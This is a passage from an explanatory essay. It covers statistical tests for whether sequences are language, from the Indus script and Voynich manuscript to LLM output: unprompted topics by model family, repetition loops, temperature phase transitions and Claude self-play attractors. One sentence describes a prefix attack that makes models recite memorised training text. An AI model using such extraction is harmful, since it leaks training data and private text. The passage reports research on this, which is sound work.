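Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg concede that a random typist with other settings might fit better, so a defender of the model could keep adjusting them. Piantadosi therefore puts more weight on what causes word frequencies. People know whole words and choose them for their meaning, and meaning affects frequency in ways that random typing can't explain. Number words, for example, become less common as the numbers get larger. Someone who has just written "pineapple" is also more likely than usual to write it again soon, because their text has a topic, which randomly typed text lacks.

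Zipf's law is still a poor test for language, even though these objections make random typing a bad theory of how people write. Piantadosi lists near-Zipfian frequencies in music and in the instructions that computer programs execute, and counts more than a dozen ways to derive the law from different assumptions. Finding the law in an unknown sequence therefore rules out little besides a source that uses all its signs equally often.

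### Tests that look at order

If someone shuffles all the words of a novel, its Zipf curve stays exactly the same. A test that depends on order has to measure how signs follow one another, and conditional entropy does this for neighbouring pairs. It is the entropy of the next sign once the current one is known, averaged over all current signs:

C = −Σᵢ P(i) Σⱼ P(j|i) log P(j|i)

P(i) is the frequency of sign *i*, and P(j|i) is the probability that sign *j* immediately follows it. For a script of 417 signs, using natural logarithms, C ranges from 0 nats if every sign has only one possible successor to about 6.03 nats if any sign is equally likely to follow any other. Languages fall in between because grammar and vocabulary limit what can come next without fixing it, so researchers have treated a middle value as evidence of language.

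To measure correlations over long distances, researchers turn the text into numbers, for instance by replacing each word with its length. They keep a running total of how far each number lies above or below the average, cut this total into windows of *n* words, subtract the best-fitting straight line within each window and measure the fluctuations that remain. The fluctuations grow as a power of *n*. If the numbers are independent, the exponent is ½. A higher exponent means that above-average stretches tend to continue, as they would when a writer stays with a subject or a style.

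*A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (2026) reports that written texts show correlations of this kind over hundreds or thousands of words. Its main purpose is to construct artificial sequences that keep a text's word frequencies and match its long-range correlations. Neither requirement involves grammar or meaning, so a sequence can pass both the word-frequency test and the long-distance test without being grammatical or meaningful.

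### The Indus script

The most public argument about such tests concerns the Indus civilisation, which flourished between about 2600 and 1900 BCE in what is now Pakistan and north-western India. It left some 4,000 undeciphered inscriptions on seals, tablets and pots. They use about 400 different signs and average about five signs each. In 2004, Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that the signs were religious or political symbols, not writing.

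In 2009, the computer scientist Rajesh Rao and his co-authors published *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script* in *Science*. They computed conditional entropies for 1,548 lines of Indus text containing 7,000 signs and compared them with those of English, Sumerian, Old Tamil, Sanskrit, human DNA, bacterial proteins and a Fortran program. They also generated two artificial sets of sequences, one in which any sign could follow any other with equal probability and one in which each sign had a single fixed successor. The Indus value was close to those of the languages, while DNA and proteins had higher values and Fortran had a lower one. Rao and his co-authors concluded only that the result made it more probable that the script represents language.

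Sproat, a computational linguist, replied that the method was useless. He mainly objected, in *Ancient Symbols, Computational Linguistics, and the Reviewing Practices* (2010), that the two artificial sets resemble no symbol system that people have used. A completely rigid system would convey nothing, and symbols rarely occur equally often because the things they stand for don't. If some signs are more common than others, a sequence can have middling conditional entropy without any rules of order. Sproat reported that independent draws from 400 signs with a Zipf exponent of 1.5 fit the Indus results very well.

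If the draws are independent, P(j|i) equals P(j), so the conditional entropy equals the ordinary entropy of the sign frequencies. For Sproat's 400 signs, that is about 2.8 nats, compared with a maximum of about 6. The value lies near the middle of the range even though no sign influences the next.

Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2010), in *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language*, said they had never claimed that entropy alone could prove a script linguistic. They extended the measurement from pairs to blocks of up to six signs. The entropy of the Indus texts stayed close to that of the languages as the blocks got longer, and they argued that Sproat's independent draws would not follow the same curve. This is a good answer to the claim that the Indus signs might have no order, but it doesn't address emblems that people arranged by some convention, the alternative Farmer, Sproat and Witzel had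 proposed.

Rao and colleagues also argued that the entropy result adds to other evidence. The Indus texts are written in lines, mostly from right to left. The signs take small added marks, as letters do in later Indian scripts, and people used them on many kinds of object. Texts found as far away as Mesopotamia use the same signs in unusual orders, perhaps because they record another language. The group compared the entropy result to seeing stripes in a dim jungle. The animal might be a zebra, but the stripes should still make an observer think a tiger is more likely.

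How much more likely depends on how many of the other animals have stripes. In Bayes' rule, the odds that a script is linguistic change by a factor of

P(result | language) / P(result | not language)

Suppose that nine in ten writing systems have middling entropy. Finding it in the Indus seals then multiplies the odds that they carry writing by nine if only one in ten non-linguistic systems has it too, but leaves the odds unchanged if nine in ten do. We can't estimate that share from DNA and Fortran, because nobody thinks the seals carry either. The argument needed a collection of real emblems and symbols.

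Sproat's 2014 paper *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* compared fourteen sets of writing with seven non-linguistic systems, including totem poles, the painted stars on Pennsylvania barns and the icons in five-day weather forecasts. The two groups were thoroughly mixed on conditional entropy. Chinese had the lowest value, and the highest belonged to the symbols of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones, which Rao and colleagues had offered as an example of rigid order. Small samples push such estimates up, as Sproat confirmed by cutting down a collection of Arabic headlines, but he didn't think the effect was large enough to explain the gap.

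His comparison greatly weakens the entropy result but doesn't show that the Indus signs are emblems. Two other measures did separate writing from non-linguistic systems, and both classed the Indus signs as non-linguistic. But Sproat found that these measures worked largely because they track average text length, and Indus inscriptions are short. A literate society that wrote only names and titles on its seals would also leave short texts. Both sides agree that a decipherment others can check would settle the matter.

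For similar reasons, it is undecided whether the Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book in an unknown script, contains meaningful text. Its word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, and some words cluster in particular parts of the book, as topic words would. But each character is easier to predict from the one before it than in ordinary European writing. Proposed explanations include an unidentified language, a cipher and a hoax. In 2004, Gordon Rugg showed that someone could produce similar-looking words by sliding a card with holes over a table of syllables. The text could therefore be meaningless, but his result doesn't show that anyone made the book this way.

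### A vocabulary found after looking

The people who tested the Indus signs at least chose a statistic and applied it to a fixed collection. For a claim about DALL-E 2, OpenAI's system for generating images from written descriptions, the evidence came from the search itself. The system often put gibberish in its pictures when a description called for writing. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022) proposed that some of this gibberish belonged to a vocabulary the model had developed internally.

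The researchers asked an image model for pictures such as two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. They then entered the nonsense words from the subtitles as new descriptions. "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced insects in about half the images and mostly other animals in the rest. When they joined the last two phrases with "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. They suggested that the farmers had been discussing birds that interfered with their vegetables.

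Daras and Dimakis themselves described the weakness of this evidence. Many of the nonsense words produced random images, and they found reliable ones only after a lot of experimenting with selected parts of the text. They also decided what each phrase meant after seeing the pictures. If "Apoploe vesrreaitais" had produced tractors or rain, they could just as easily have concluded that the farmers were talking about those.

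Others soon varied the prompts. Benjamin Hilton reported on Twitter that the insect phrase produced images of sea creatures when he added "3D render" and grandmothers when he added "cartoon". He thought chance was the most likely explanation, but granted that the bird phrase was oddly consistent. Daras and Dimakis had found that even this phrase produced flying insects instead of birds in certain styles.

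So at least one meaningless phrase probably did lead to flying animals far more often than chance would explain. But a vocabulary would require many words that keep their meanings when the surrounding words change. Daras and Dimakis offered a plainer explanation alongside their bolder one. The part of the system that converts text into numbers must place every string somewhere, and it may place that phrase close to the word "bird".

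### Fixing the test first

Researchers can guard against false positives by writing down, before they look at the data, which statistic they will compute, on which text, and what value will count as a success. Otherwise, they can keep trying statistics until one meets the threshold for success. If each of twenty independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64%.

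Researchers then need a null model that shares everything with the real text except the property they are testing for. To test whether word order matters, they can shuffle the words, which keeps every word's frequency but destroys the order. To test whether a text has more structure than its pairs of neighbouring words account for, they can generate sequences with Shannon's word-pair method. If the real text scores higher than 999 such sequences, it has done something that a sequence generated the same way would do only about once in a thousand attempts. What such a result means depends on the null model. Indus texts easily score higher than a model in which all signs are equally common, but this hardly helps to show whether they record language.

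The last step is to repeat the test on samples that weren't used to find the pattern. Piantadosi gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose all the words in a language are equally common. In any one sample, some will appear more often by chance, so a graph of count against rank will slope downwards if both come from that sample, as though there were a law to explain. The slope disappears if the ranks come from one half of the sample and the counts from the other. Similarly, someone who reads a thousand pieces of unprompted output like Aisling's story and notices how many mention dreams should count how many of the next thousand do.

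### Testing a model trained on the answers

Even a well-designed version of these tests reveals little about a modern language model, because training rewards the model for matching the statistics that they measure. The average loss in training has two parts:

average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here *p* stands for the probabilities in the training text and *q* for the model's. H(p) is the unpredictability of the text, which the model can't change. D measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the text's, and it is zero only when they match. A well-trained model will therefore use common and rare words in about the right proportions and follow each word with about the right range of successors, so output with the conditional entropy of English shows that the training worked.

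Passing these tests doesn't require a large network either. Text generated from a table of word-pair counts, taken from enough English, would reproduce both the Zipf curve and the conditional entropy of neighbouring words. It would not reproduce correlations between words further apart. The model does better there, but it learned from text that contains those correlations.

Berman likewise argues that researchers should treat a Zipf curve in model output as a baseline, not as evidence of understanding. But he goes too far when he suggests that random typing could also account for the way words cluster in model output. Independent draws can't produce clusters, as he acknowledges when he lists his model's limitations.

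*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) cites earlier findings that model text follows Zipf's law. It compares text by people with text by Llama and Qwen models, looking for differences in the slopes rather than in whether the law holds, and estimates the slopes separately for common and rare words. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found resemblances of the same general kind in group behaviour on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents.

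*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found very similar frequency curves for single words in human and model text. For sequences of several words, the curves fall more steeply in model text, and the gap widens as the sequences get longer. The models also use fewer different words and phrases for the amount they write. They reuse stock phrases, which one would also expect at a low sampling temperature, regardless of what else a model can do.

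That comparison includes Samuel Beckett's *Lessness*, which uses 166 different words in its first half and adds none in its second, because Beckett wrote sixty sentences, ordered them by drawing lots and then used all sixty again in a new order. It had the least variety of any text compared, and the models fell between it and ordinary human writing, so a test that used variety to measure intelligence would have ranked Beckett below the models.

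## What models write when given no topic

Well-trained language models have nearly the same word frequencies, because training pushes all of them towards the statistics of human text, but they differ much more in the topics they write about when unprompted.

Kwon and Zou compared sixteen models from four families: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama, and the Chinese families DeepSeek and Qwen. The models ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. Anyone can download and run them, so no company could add a hidden system prompt. Each model produced 16,000 samples, and the researchers' program picked a topic-neutral opening at random for each one. The program also used a common cut-off called top-p, set at 0.9, so at every step it drew only from the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

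### Four families and their subjects

The output covered 123 subjects with at least 50 samples each, including archaeology, cooking and fashion, but the model families differed greatly in how much they wrote about each.

| Family | Models tested | Characteristic subjects | Mathematics and programming together | Programming text rated advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | Programming (27.1%), mathematics (24.6%) | 51.7% | 68.2% |
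| DeepSeek | 2 | Religion (4.6%) | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| Qwen | 7 | Multiple-choice exam questions | 22.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama | 5 | Literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) | Lowest of the four | 27.6% |

Religion made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's output but less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. The families also differed within a subject. When they wrote about programming, GPT-OSS wrote mostly about designing algorithms, Llama and Qwen about Python, and DeepSeek about Fortran, a language from the 1950s. In one sample, a GPT-OSS model continued "In fact," with "it's a known problem from the USACO (maybe)", a reference to an American programming contest, and then planned a solution.

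GPT-OSS-120B, itself one of the sixteen models, labelled all 256,000 texts by subject. To check for bias, Kwon and Zou had Claude and Gemini models relabel about an eighth of them. GPT-OSS's labels matched Claude's 75% of the time and Gemini's 72%, and all three agreed on 63%. Many of the disagreements concerned text that fits two labels, such as medicine and biology. Mathematics and programming made up more than half of GPT-OSS's output whichever model did the labelling, so the large differences between models are probably real. Small differences, such as Qwen's 2.6% religious text against Llama's 1.9%, are less certain. The labellers could also agree on a wrong label, and the only human check was a rough look at about 200 labels.

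Claude produced the difficulty ratings in the last column by sorting 31,732 samples of mathematics and programming into four levels. With Gemini as the rater, the gaps between model families shrank, though GPT-OSS still produced the most advanced material. The rater was told to judge how difficult the material was, not whether it was correct, and to put all contest-style problems in the top level, so even an incorrect solution to an olympiad problem would count as expert.

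### Training as the likely cause

The obvious explanation is that each model family writes about what its developers trained it on. Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen produces exam questions because its training included many of them, and that mathematics and programming rank high in every family because developers care about scores in those subjects. Both are plausible, but they are hypotheses that Kwon and Zou didn't check against the training data.

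They also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think about?* (2026), a summary from Together AI, where both researchers work, describes the output as a glimpse of the model "before alignment and prompting take over". But all sixteen models had already gone through alignment, which here means the later training that turns a network into an assistant, and leaving out the chat template doesn't undo it.

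Better evidence comes from models whose training text is public. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares what such models write without a prompt to what they write under a prefix attack, in which a researcher supplies the beginning of a training document to make the model recite the rest. The models reproduced about as much training text unprompted as they did under attack. For one model, OLMo 3, the longest copied stretch in an unprompted sample averaged 53 tokens, twice the average under attack. Another model, DFM Decoder, mostly wrote Danish when it had no prompt, and 11% of its samples contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from Dynaword, one of the text collections in its training. Long quotations therefore account for only part of unprompted output. A model can also write new sentences on subjects that were common in its training.

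If training determines the subjects, they are a poor guide to ability. The share of unprompted output on a subject measures one probability, and competence in that subject depends on another:

P(subject | neutral opening)  and  P(correct answer | question on the subject)

A question changes the probabilities of all the tokens that follow, so a model can be very unlikely to write about law unprompted but very likely to answer a legal question correctly. GPT-OSS could therefore write so little about law without being worse at it. Kwon and Zou cite a legal benchmark for that comparison but give no scores, so their remark is more a caution than a measurement, though the reasoning is sound.

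### How a loop takes hold

Some unprompted output gets stuck repeating one phrase. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) is the standard reference for this degenerate text. Kwon and Zou counted a sample as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters appeared at least five times in a row and filled at least 5% of the text. By this definition, 6.8% of all samples were degenerate, with rates of 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. More than 96% of the loops continued until the output reached its length limit.

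Loops persist because each repetition makes the next one more probable. This can happen even if training text seldom repeats itself. In a simplified example, one text in a thousand repeats a phrase forever once it has started, like a web page with a broken footer. In the other 999, a phrase that has just appeared has a 10% chance of appearing again immediately. Each repeat makes it more likely that the text is one of the endless ones, so a model that has learned these proportions gives the next repeat a higher probability.

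| Repeats so far | Probability that the text is endless | Probability of another repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | 91% | 92% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

For example, three repeats are certain in an endless text but have a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand, in an ordinary one. This cancels the thousand-to-one odds against an endless text, so the two are now about equally likely. The probability of a fourth repeat is then roughly 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

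The model is predicting its own output, and the first repeats in it occurred by chance during random sampling. Its predictions would be good if somebody else had written the text.

The top-p cut-off makes escape even harder. A phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if the phrase has a probability of 92%, every token in it has at least 92%. A cut-off of 0.9 then keeps only that token. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) calls such a position locked, meaning that the program is certain to pick the loop's next token. In the example, the loop locks after four repeats and never ends. Kwon and Zou used the same cut-off, which probably helps explain why nearly all their loops ran to the limit. Without the cut-off, a loop that had reached four repeats would still have a 91% chance of going on forever, because the chance of escape shrinks about tenfold with each further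 repeat.

Experiments support this account. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), researchers trained small models on an artificial task and made one training example in a thousand an endless loop. As one of these models repeated itself, its probability of returning to the start of the loop rose towards 1. In a model trained without the looping examples, that probability stayed roughly constant. In *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), researchers gave a language model the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" again and again, and the probabilities of the sentence's tokens quickly approached their maximum. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into the context of models that listen and speak at the same time. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models repeated it over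 the next twenty seconds.

Researchers still disagree about what causes repetition in model output. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation. The first is that repetition in the training text produces repetition in the output. Its supporters have trained GPT-2, a small model, on more and less repetitive text and found that more repetitive text led to more repetitive output. The second is that the trained network develops components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The explanations overlap, since repetition in the training text also affects whether those components form. The experiments that could separate them have used only a few models, all trained in much the same way.

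The repeated phrases also carry traces of training. Conversational phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in about 27% of GPT-OSS's and Qwen's degenerate samples, although there was no user to address. Other loops repeated the answer to an exam question. A Llama loop contained links to real Facebook and Instagram accounts, though most of the links that Kwon and Zou found in such text were invalid. One DeepSeek loop included a mathematics question from a "human" and a solution from "gpt", in a common format for training data. Kwon and Zou couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had memorised the exchange or made it up.

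Loops also occur outside experiments that omit the chat template. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes them as a continuing problem in long chats, in small models that people run on their own computers, and in models whose parameters have been rounded to save memory. The same model can write a sensible page and then fill the next by repeating one sentence, so a loop is weak evidence about what the model can do when it isn't looping.

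### From repetition to disorder

Low sampling temperatures make a model more likely to repeat itself in loops, and high ones eventually make its output incoherent. Physicists have asked whether the change between these extremes is gradual or resembles a phase transition, such as a heated magnet's abrupt loss of magnetism.

Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, generated text at many temperatures with Pythia, a small model of 160 million parameters. They replaced each word with its part of speech and measured how strongly the presence of a proper noun at one position was related to the presence of another further on. At a temperature of 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero however far apart the positions were, because the text was repeating itself. One sample kept returning to "The number of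 schools in the United States". At 1.6, the correlation soon disappeared. Close to 1, it fell as a power of the distance:

C ∝ (Δt)^−0.2

Doubling the distance therefore reduced the correlation by only about 13%. Correlations in human writing also decline slowly, and the model's output resembled human text most closely near this temperature, by a standard measure of fit. Nakaishi and colleagues concluded that natural language lies near a boundary between repetition and disorder.

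They found no transition in the untrained network or after 16 steps of training, and a clear one from about step 128. The transition therefore depends on what the network has learned as well as on the temperature formula. Their conclusion about natural language needs more caution. Training fits a model's probabilities to human text at a temperature of 1, so its output should resemble human text most closely near 1, whether or not language has anything in common with magnets. This doesn't explain the more interesting part of their result, which is how sharply the correlations change there.

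Later tests broadly agree but differ on the details. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) distinguishes periodic, critical and amorphous text and places the transition at a temperature of about 0.8. It reports correlations that follow a power law over distances of up to 2,000 words at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes all passed from meaningful text to nonsense at the same temperature. If so, the transition temperature does not measure ability, since larger models in the same series generally do better on tests.

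A phase transition in a model's output is no more a sign of thought than a Zipf curve is, because processes that express no meaning can produce similar changes. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) found one such change, at a temperature of about 0.5, in a program that picks words by their overall frequency and ignores their neighbours. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) reports a phase transition and power-law correlations in an artificial language generated by random rules. The 2024 paper also found that the behaviour of language models depended strongly on the prompt, with many prompts showing a transition at a temperature near 1, at a much lower temperature, or both.

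### Later training narrows the output

Pythia had only been pretrained. In models that developers have gone on to train as assistants, temperature has less effect, because fewer plausible tokens remain to choose from. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with a quantity called the branching factor:

B = exp(H / N)

The branching factor, B = exp(H/N), measures how many tokens a model is effectively choosing among at each step, on average. H is the entropy of the whole output, computed with natural logarithms, and N is its length in tokens. If a model chose evenly among four tokens at every step, B would be 4. In most of the study's comparisons, later training reduced B by a factor of two to five, with the largest falls in the first few tokens.

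Some of that gap may come from the chat template they applied to the assistant models, which also narrowed the metaphors in Kwon and Zou's experiment. But the template can't explain the whole gap, because when Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of a model during its later training, the branching factor fell as training progressed. For a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the larger drop came from training the model to imitate example answers, while for the 13-billion-parameter version it came from training on people's preferences between answers.

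Another of their experiments suggests that later training mostly selects from what the network could already write. A large pretrained model wrote most of a text, and a smaller assistant model supplied one word whenever the large model's confidence in the next token was low. A few such words, most of them near the beginning, were enough to lower the branching factor. An opening such as "Sure" seems to steer the pretrained model toward a narrow set of continuations it could already produce.

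The branching factor also tends to fall as a text gets longer, even in models with only pretraining and even when the prompt is a string of random characters. To test whether the model's own words were responsible, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then declined again as the model continued. So a model's own output narrows what it writes next, and training after pretraining adds to the effect.

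The narrowing affects subjects as well as wording. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) took eight prompts that left the topic open and sampled fifty continuations of each from a pretrained model and from its assistant version. The assistant covered far fewer topics on every prompt. A strong leaning towards certain subjects therefore comes partly from developers, often as a side effect of making the model helpful.

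### When different models give the same answer

Models from different companies also write similar text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together, and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both returned "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

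How surprising this is depends on how similar one should expect the answers to be. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of about 0.1 between answers to unrelated requests, though the revised version of their paper describes this only as a guide to the scale. Answers to the same request will score higher anyway because they share a topic and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter null model from pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they sorted the ideas, 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction.

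The similarity between models' answers is easier to see in their metaphors than in the similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often they would do so if asked the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to measure this with a small online survey, but dropped it because they suspected that most of the replies came from language models.

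When models agree on a metaphor about time, their agreement is not a sign of skill in the way that agreement on a hard sum can be. If ten students work separately and get the same answer to a sum, it is probably right, because there are many ways to be wrong. There is no correct metaphor for time, and the models may not be independent either. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models' developers may have used overlapping data or trained on text from other models, but do not settle on a cause.

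Models can give similar answers to the same request and still differ by family when they have no request, as they did in Kwon and Zou's samples. These differences are primarily evidence of training. Given the embedding of a single unprompted text, a simple classifier identified the model's family 80.4% of the time but the individual model only 49.6% of the time. It mostly confused models that differed in size. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B divided their output among subjects in almost the same way, with a similarity of 0.94 out of 1, although one has six times as many parameters as the other. The thinking and non-thinking versions of a large Qwen model scored 0.93, while the two DeepSeek models resembled each other less. One would expect size to matter more if the choice of subject mainly reflected a model's capability. Models of different sizes in the same family tend to share training data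 and methods, and their unprompted output is similar too.

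## What happens when models read their own output

When a model's output becomes its next input, the model's preferences act again on text they have already shaped. This happens when a program repeatedly asks a model to rewrite its own text, when two copies of a model talk to each other, and when an agent starts each round of work from its own notes. Over many rounds, a preference too weak to notice in one reply can come to dominate the text.

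Suppose that a model tends to answer a little more warmly than the message it is answering. Let *x* be the share of sentences in a message that express warmth, and suppose that each reply follows the rule

xₙ₊₁ = 0.9xₙ + 0.08

A second copy of the model then answers by the same rule, and so on.

| Rule and starting share | After 1 reply | After 5 | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push of 0.08, starting at 10% | 17% | 39% | 56% | 77% |
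| Push of 0.08, starting at 100% | 98% | 92% | 87% | 81% |
| Push of 0.04, starting at 10% | 13% | 22% | 30% | 39% |

In the first two rows, the share approaches 80%, the solution of x = 0.9x + 0.08. This is a fixed point, a value that the rule leaves unchanged. Each reply removes a tenth of the remaining distance to it, so a cool conversation gets warmer and an entirely warm one cools slightly. This fixed point is also an attractor, a state that a repeated process tends to reach from many starting points.

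The last row describes a model with half the push. After one reply, the two models are at 13% and 17%, a difference a reader could hardly notice, but after thirty replies they are at 39% and 77%. With this rule, the fixed point is always ten times the push, so a model can end at an extreme without having an extreme preference. Real conversations involve chance and many preferences at once, but they can amplify small differences in the same way.

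### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for fifteen rounds. They used 1,000 English sentences written by people, and also tested four of the models on Chinese.

The wording began to alternate between versions, even though most sentences have many possible paraphrases. One sentence was about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. By the seventh round, GPT-4o-mini's paraphrase described it as a safeguard to prevent a majority from "dominating" the minority. In the eighth round, the safeguard became a protection, "prevent" became "stop" and "dominating" became "overpowering". The ninth round reversed all three changes.

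Wang and colleagues measured this with a score that compares each version with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − (1 / (M − 2)) Σᵢ₌₃ᴹ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Tᵢ is the text after round *i*, M is the number of rounds, and *d* is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that every version exactly matches the one two rounds before. In English, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and the smallest Qwen model scored 0.86. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone can't establish a cycle. But when Wang and colleagues compared every round with every other, the even-numbered versions resembled each other, as did the odd-numbered ones, and the two groups clearly differed.

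The alternation probably has two steps because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. The instruction also discourages the model from returning the text unchanged, so it switches between two versions instead of repeating one. Over the rounds, the model could predict each new version more easily from the previous one, and could predict the previous one from the new one almost as easily. Other reversible tasks, such as polishing a paragraph or translating it back and forth, produced similar cycles, with scores from 0.65 to 0.87.

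This cycle differs from the phrase loops in degenerate text, where the input includes earlier repetitions that the model can copy. In the paraphrasing experiment, each input contained only the latest version. The procedure did favour convergence, because Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable. But the cycle persisted when they switched at random between four wordings of the instruction, and when they alternated between four models from three companies, so it can't depend on the quirks of a single model.

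The paraphrase cycle is a useful null model for judging stranger cases. It is regular and robust, and many different sentences lead to it, but nobody would take it as evidence that GPT-4o-mini is deeply interested in safeguards.

### Two copies of Claude

In self-play, two copies of a model talk to each other, so they have the same biases and each responds to text those biases have shaped. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic counted words in 200 such conversations of thirty turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, an average of 96 times, while "eternal" averaged 54 uses and "love" 53. In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and their messages became spiritual or poetic. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often expressed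 in Sanskrit words, emoji or nearly empty messages. In one conversation, the copies exchanged "Namaste" and then stage directions for silence.

Some of the averages come from very uneven behaviour. Spiral emoji appeared an average of 15 times per conversation, or about 3,000 times in total, but 2,725 of them were in a single conversation.

Anthropic called this ending a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had not intentionally trained Claude to behave this way. In automated safety tests that gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations also reached this state within fifty turns. One began with plans for a criminal network and ended with a poem about a "gateless gate".

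Later models behaved differently. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) compares several generations of Claude, again with 200 thirty-turn conversations per model.

| Model | Characteristic main topic | Characteristic ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Blissful affirmations and symbols (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emoji sent back and forth (57%) |
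| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

The blissful ending stopped appearing with the 4.5 generation. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The average number of emoji per conversation fell from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

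Part of the change in topic may come from how the conversations were labeled. The uncertainty in Mythos Preview's conversations was mostly about its own experience, and one typical conversation opened with the question "What's your experience like right now?" Another reader could reasonably have labeled that conversation as being about consciousness. Labeling doesn't explain the change in endings as easily, because an exchange of infinity symbols looks very different from a coherent discussion of how to say goodbye.

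The set-up helped produce that discussion, because the program connecting the two copies requested another message until the thirtieth turn and neither copy could leave. In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and then tried to stop. One wrote that it would let the next symbol be the last word, the other thanked it for the gift, and a turtle emoji followed. Anthropic also noted that any small task the copies invented for themselves faded within a few turns.

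Something similar happened when Anthropic's testers sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", over and over. After about seven puzzled replies, the model typically began a story, quiz or newsletter and made it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. In one story, eleven animals from "Hi-topia" set out to confront Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. The replies eventually shrank to single emoji or to "hi". The user's messages never changed, so the animals and their quest had to develop from the model's earlier replies.

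Anthropic's results conflict with those of another group. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, connected copies of seven models for sixty messages and reported that four usually reached spiritual bliss: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reported that the blissful ending had vanished in the generation that includes Claude Sonnet 4.5.

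The difference may lie partly in the instructions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told each copy to explore any direction "that calls to you" and to engage "authentically", which already sounds a little spiritual. They also defined bliss more broadly, including conversations that had shrunk to symbols, while Anthropic counted exchanges of single emoji separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the conversations, and most of the results rest on five conversations per model. These differences could explain the conflict, but someone would have to apply both definitions to the same transcripts to find out.

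Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no section on self-play and so doesn't extend the comparison.

### What could explain the drift

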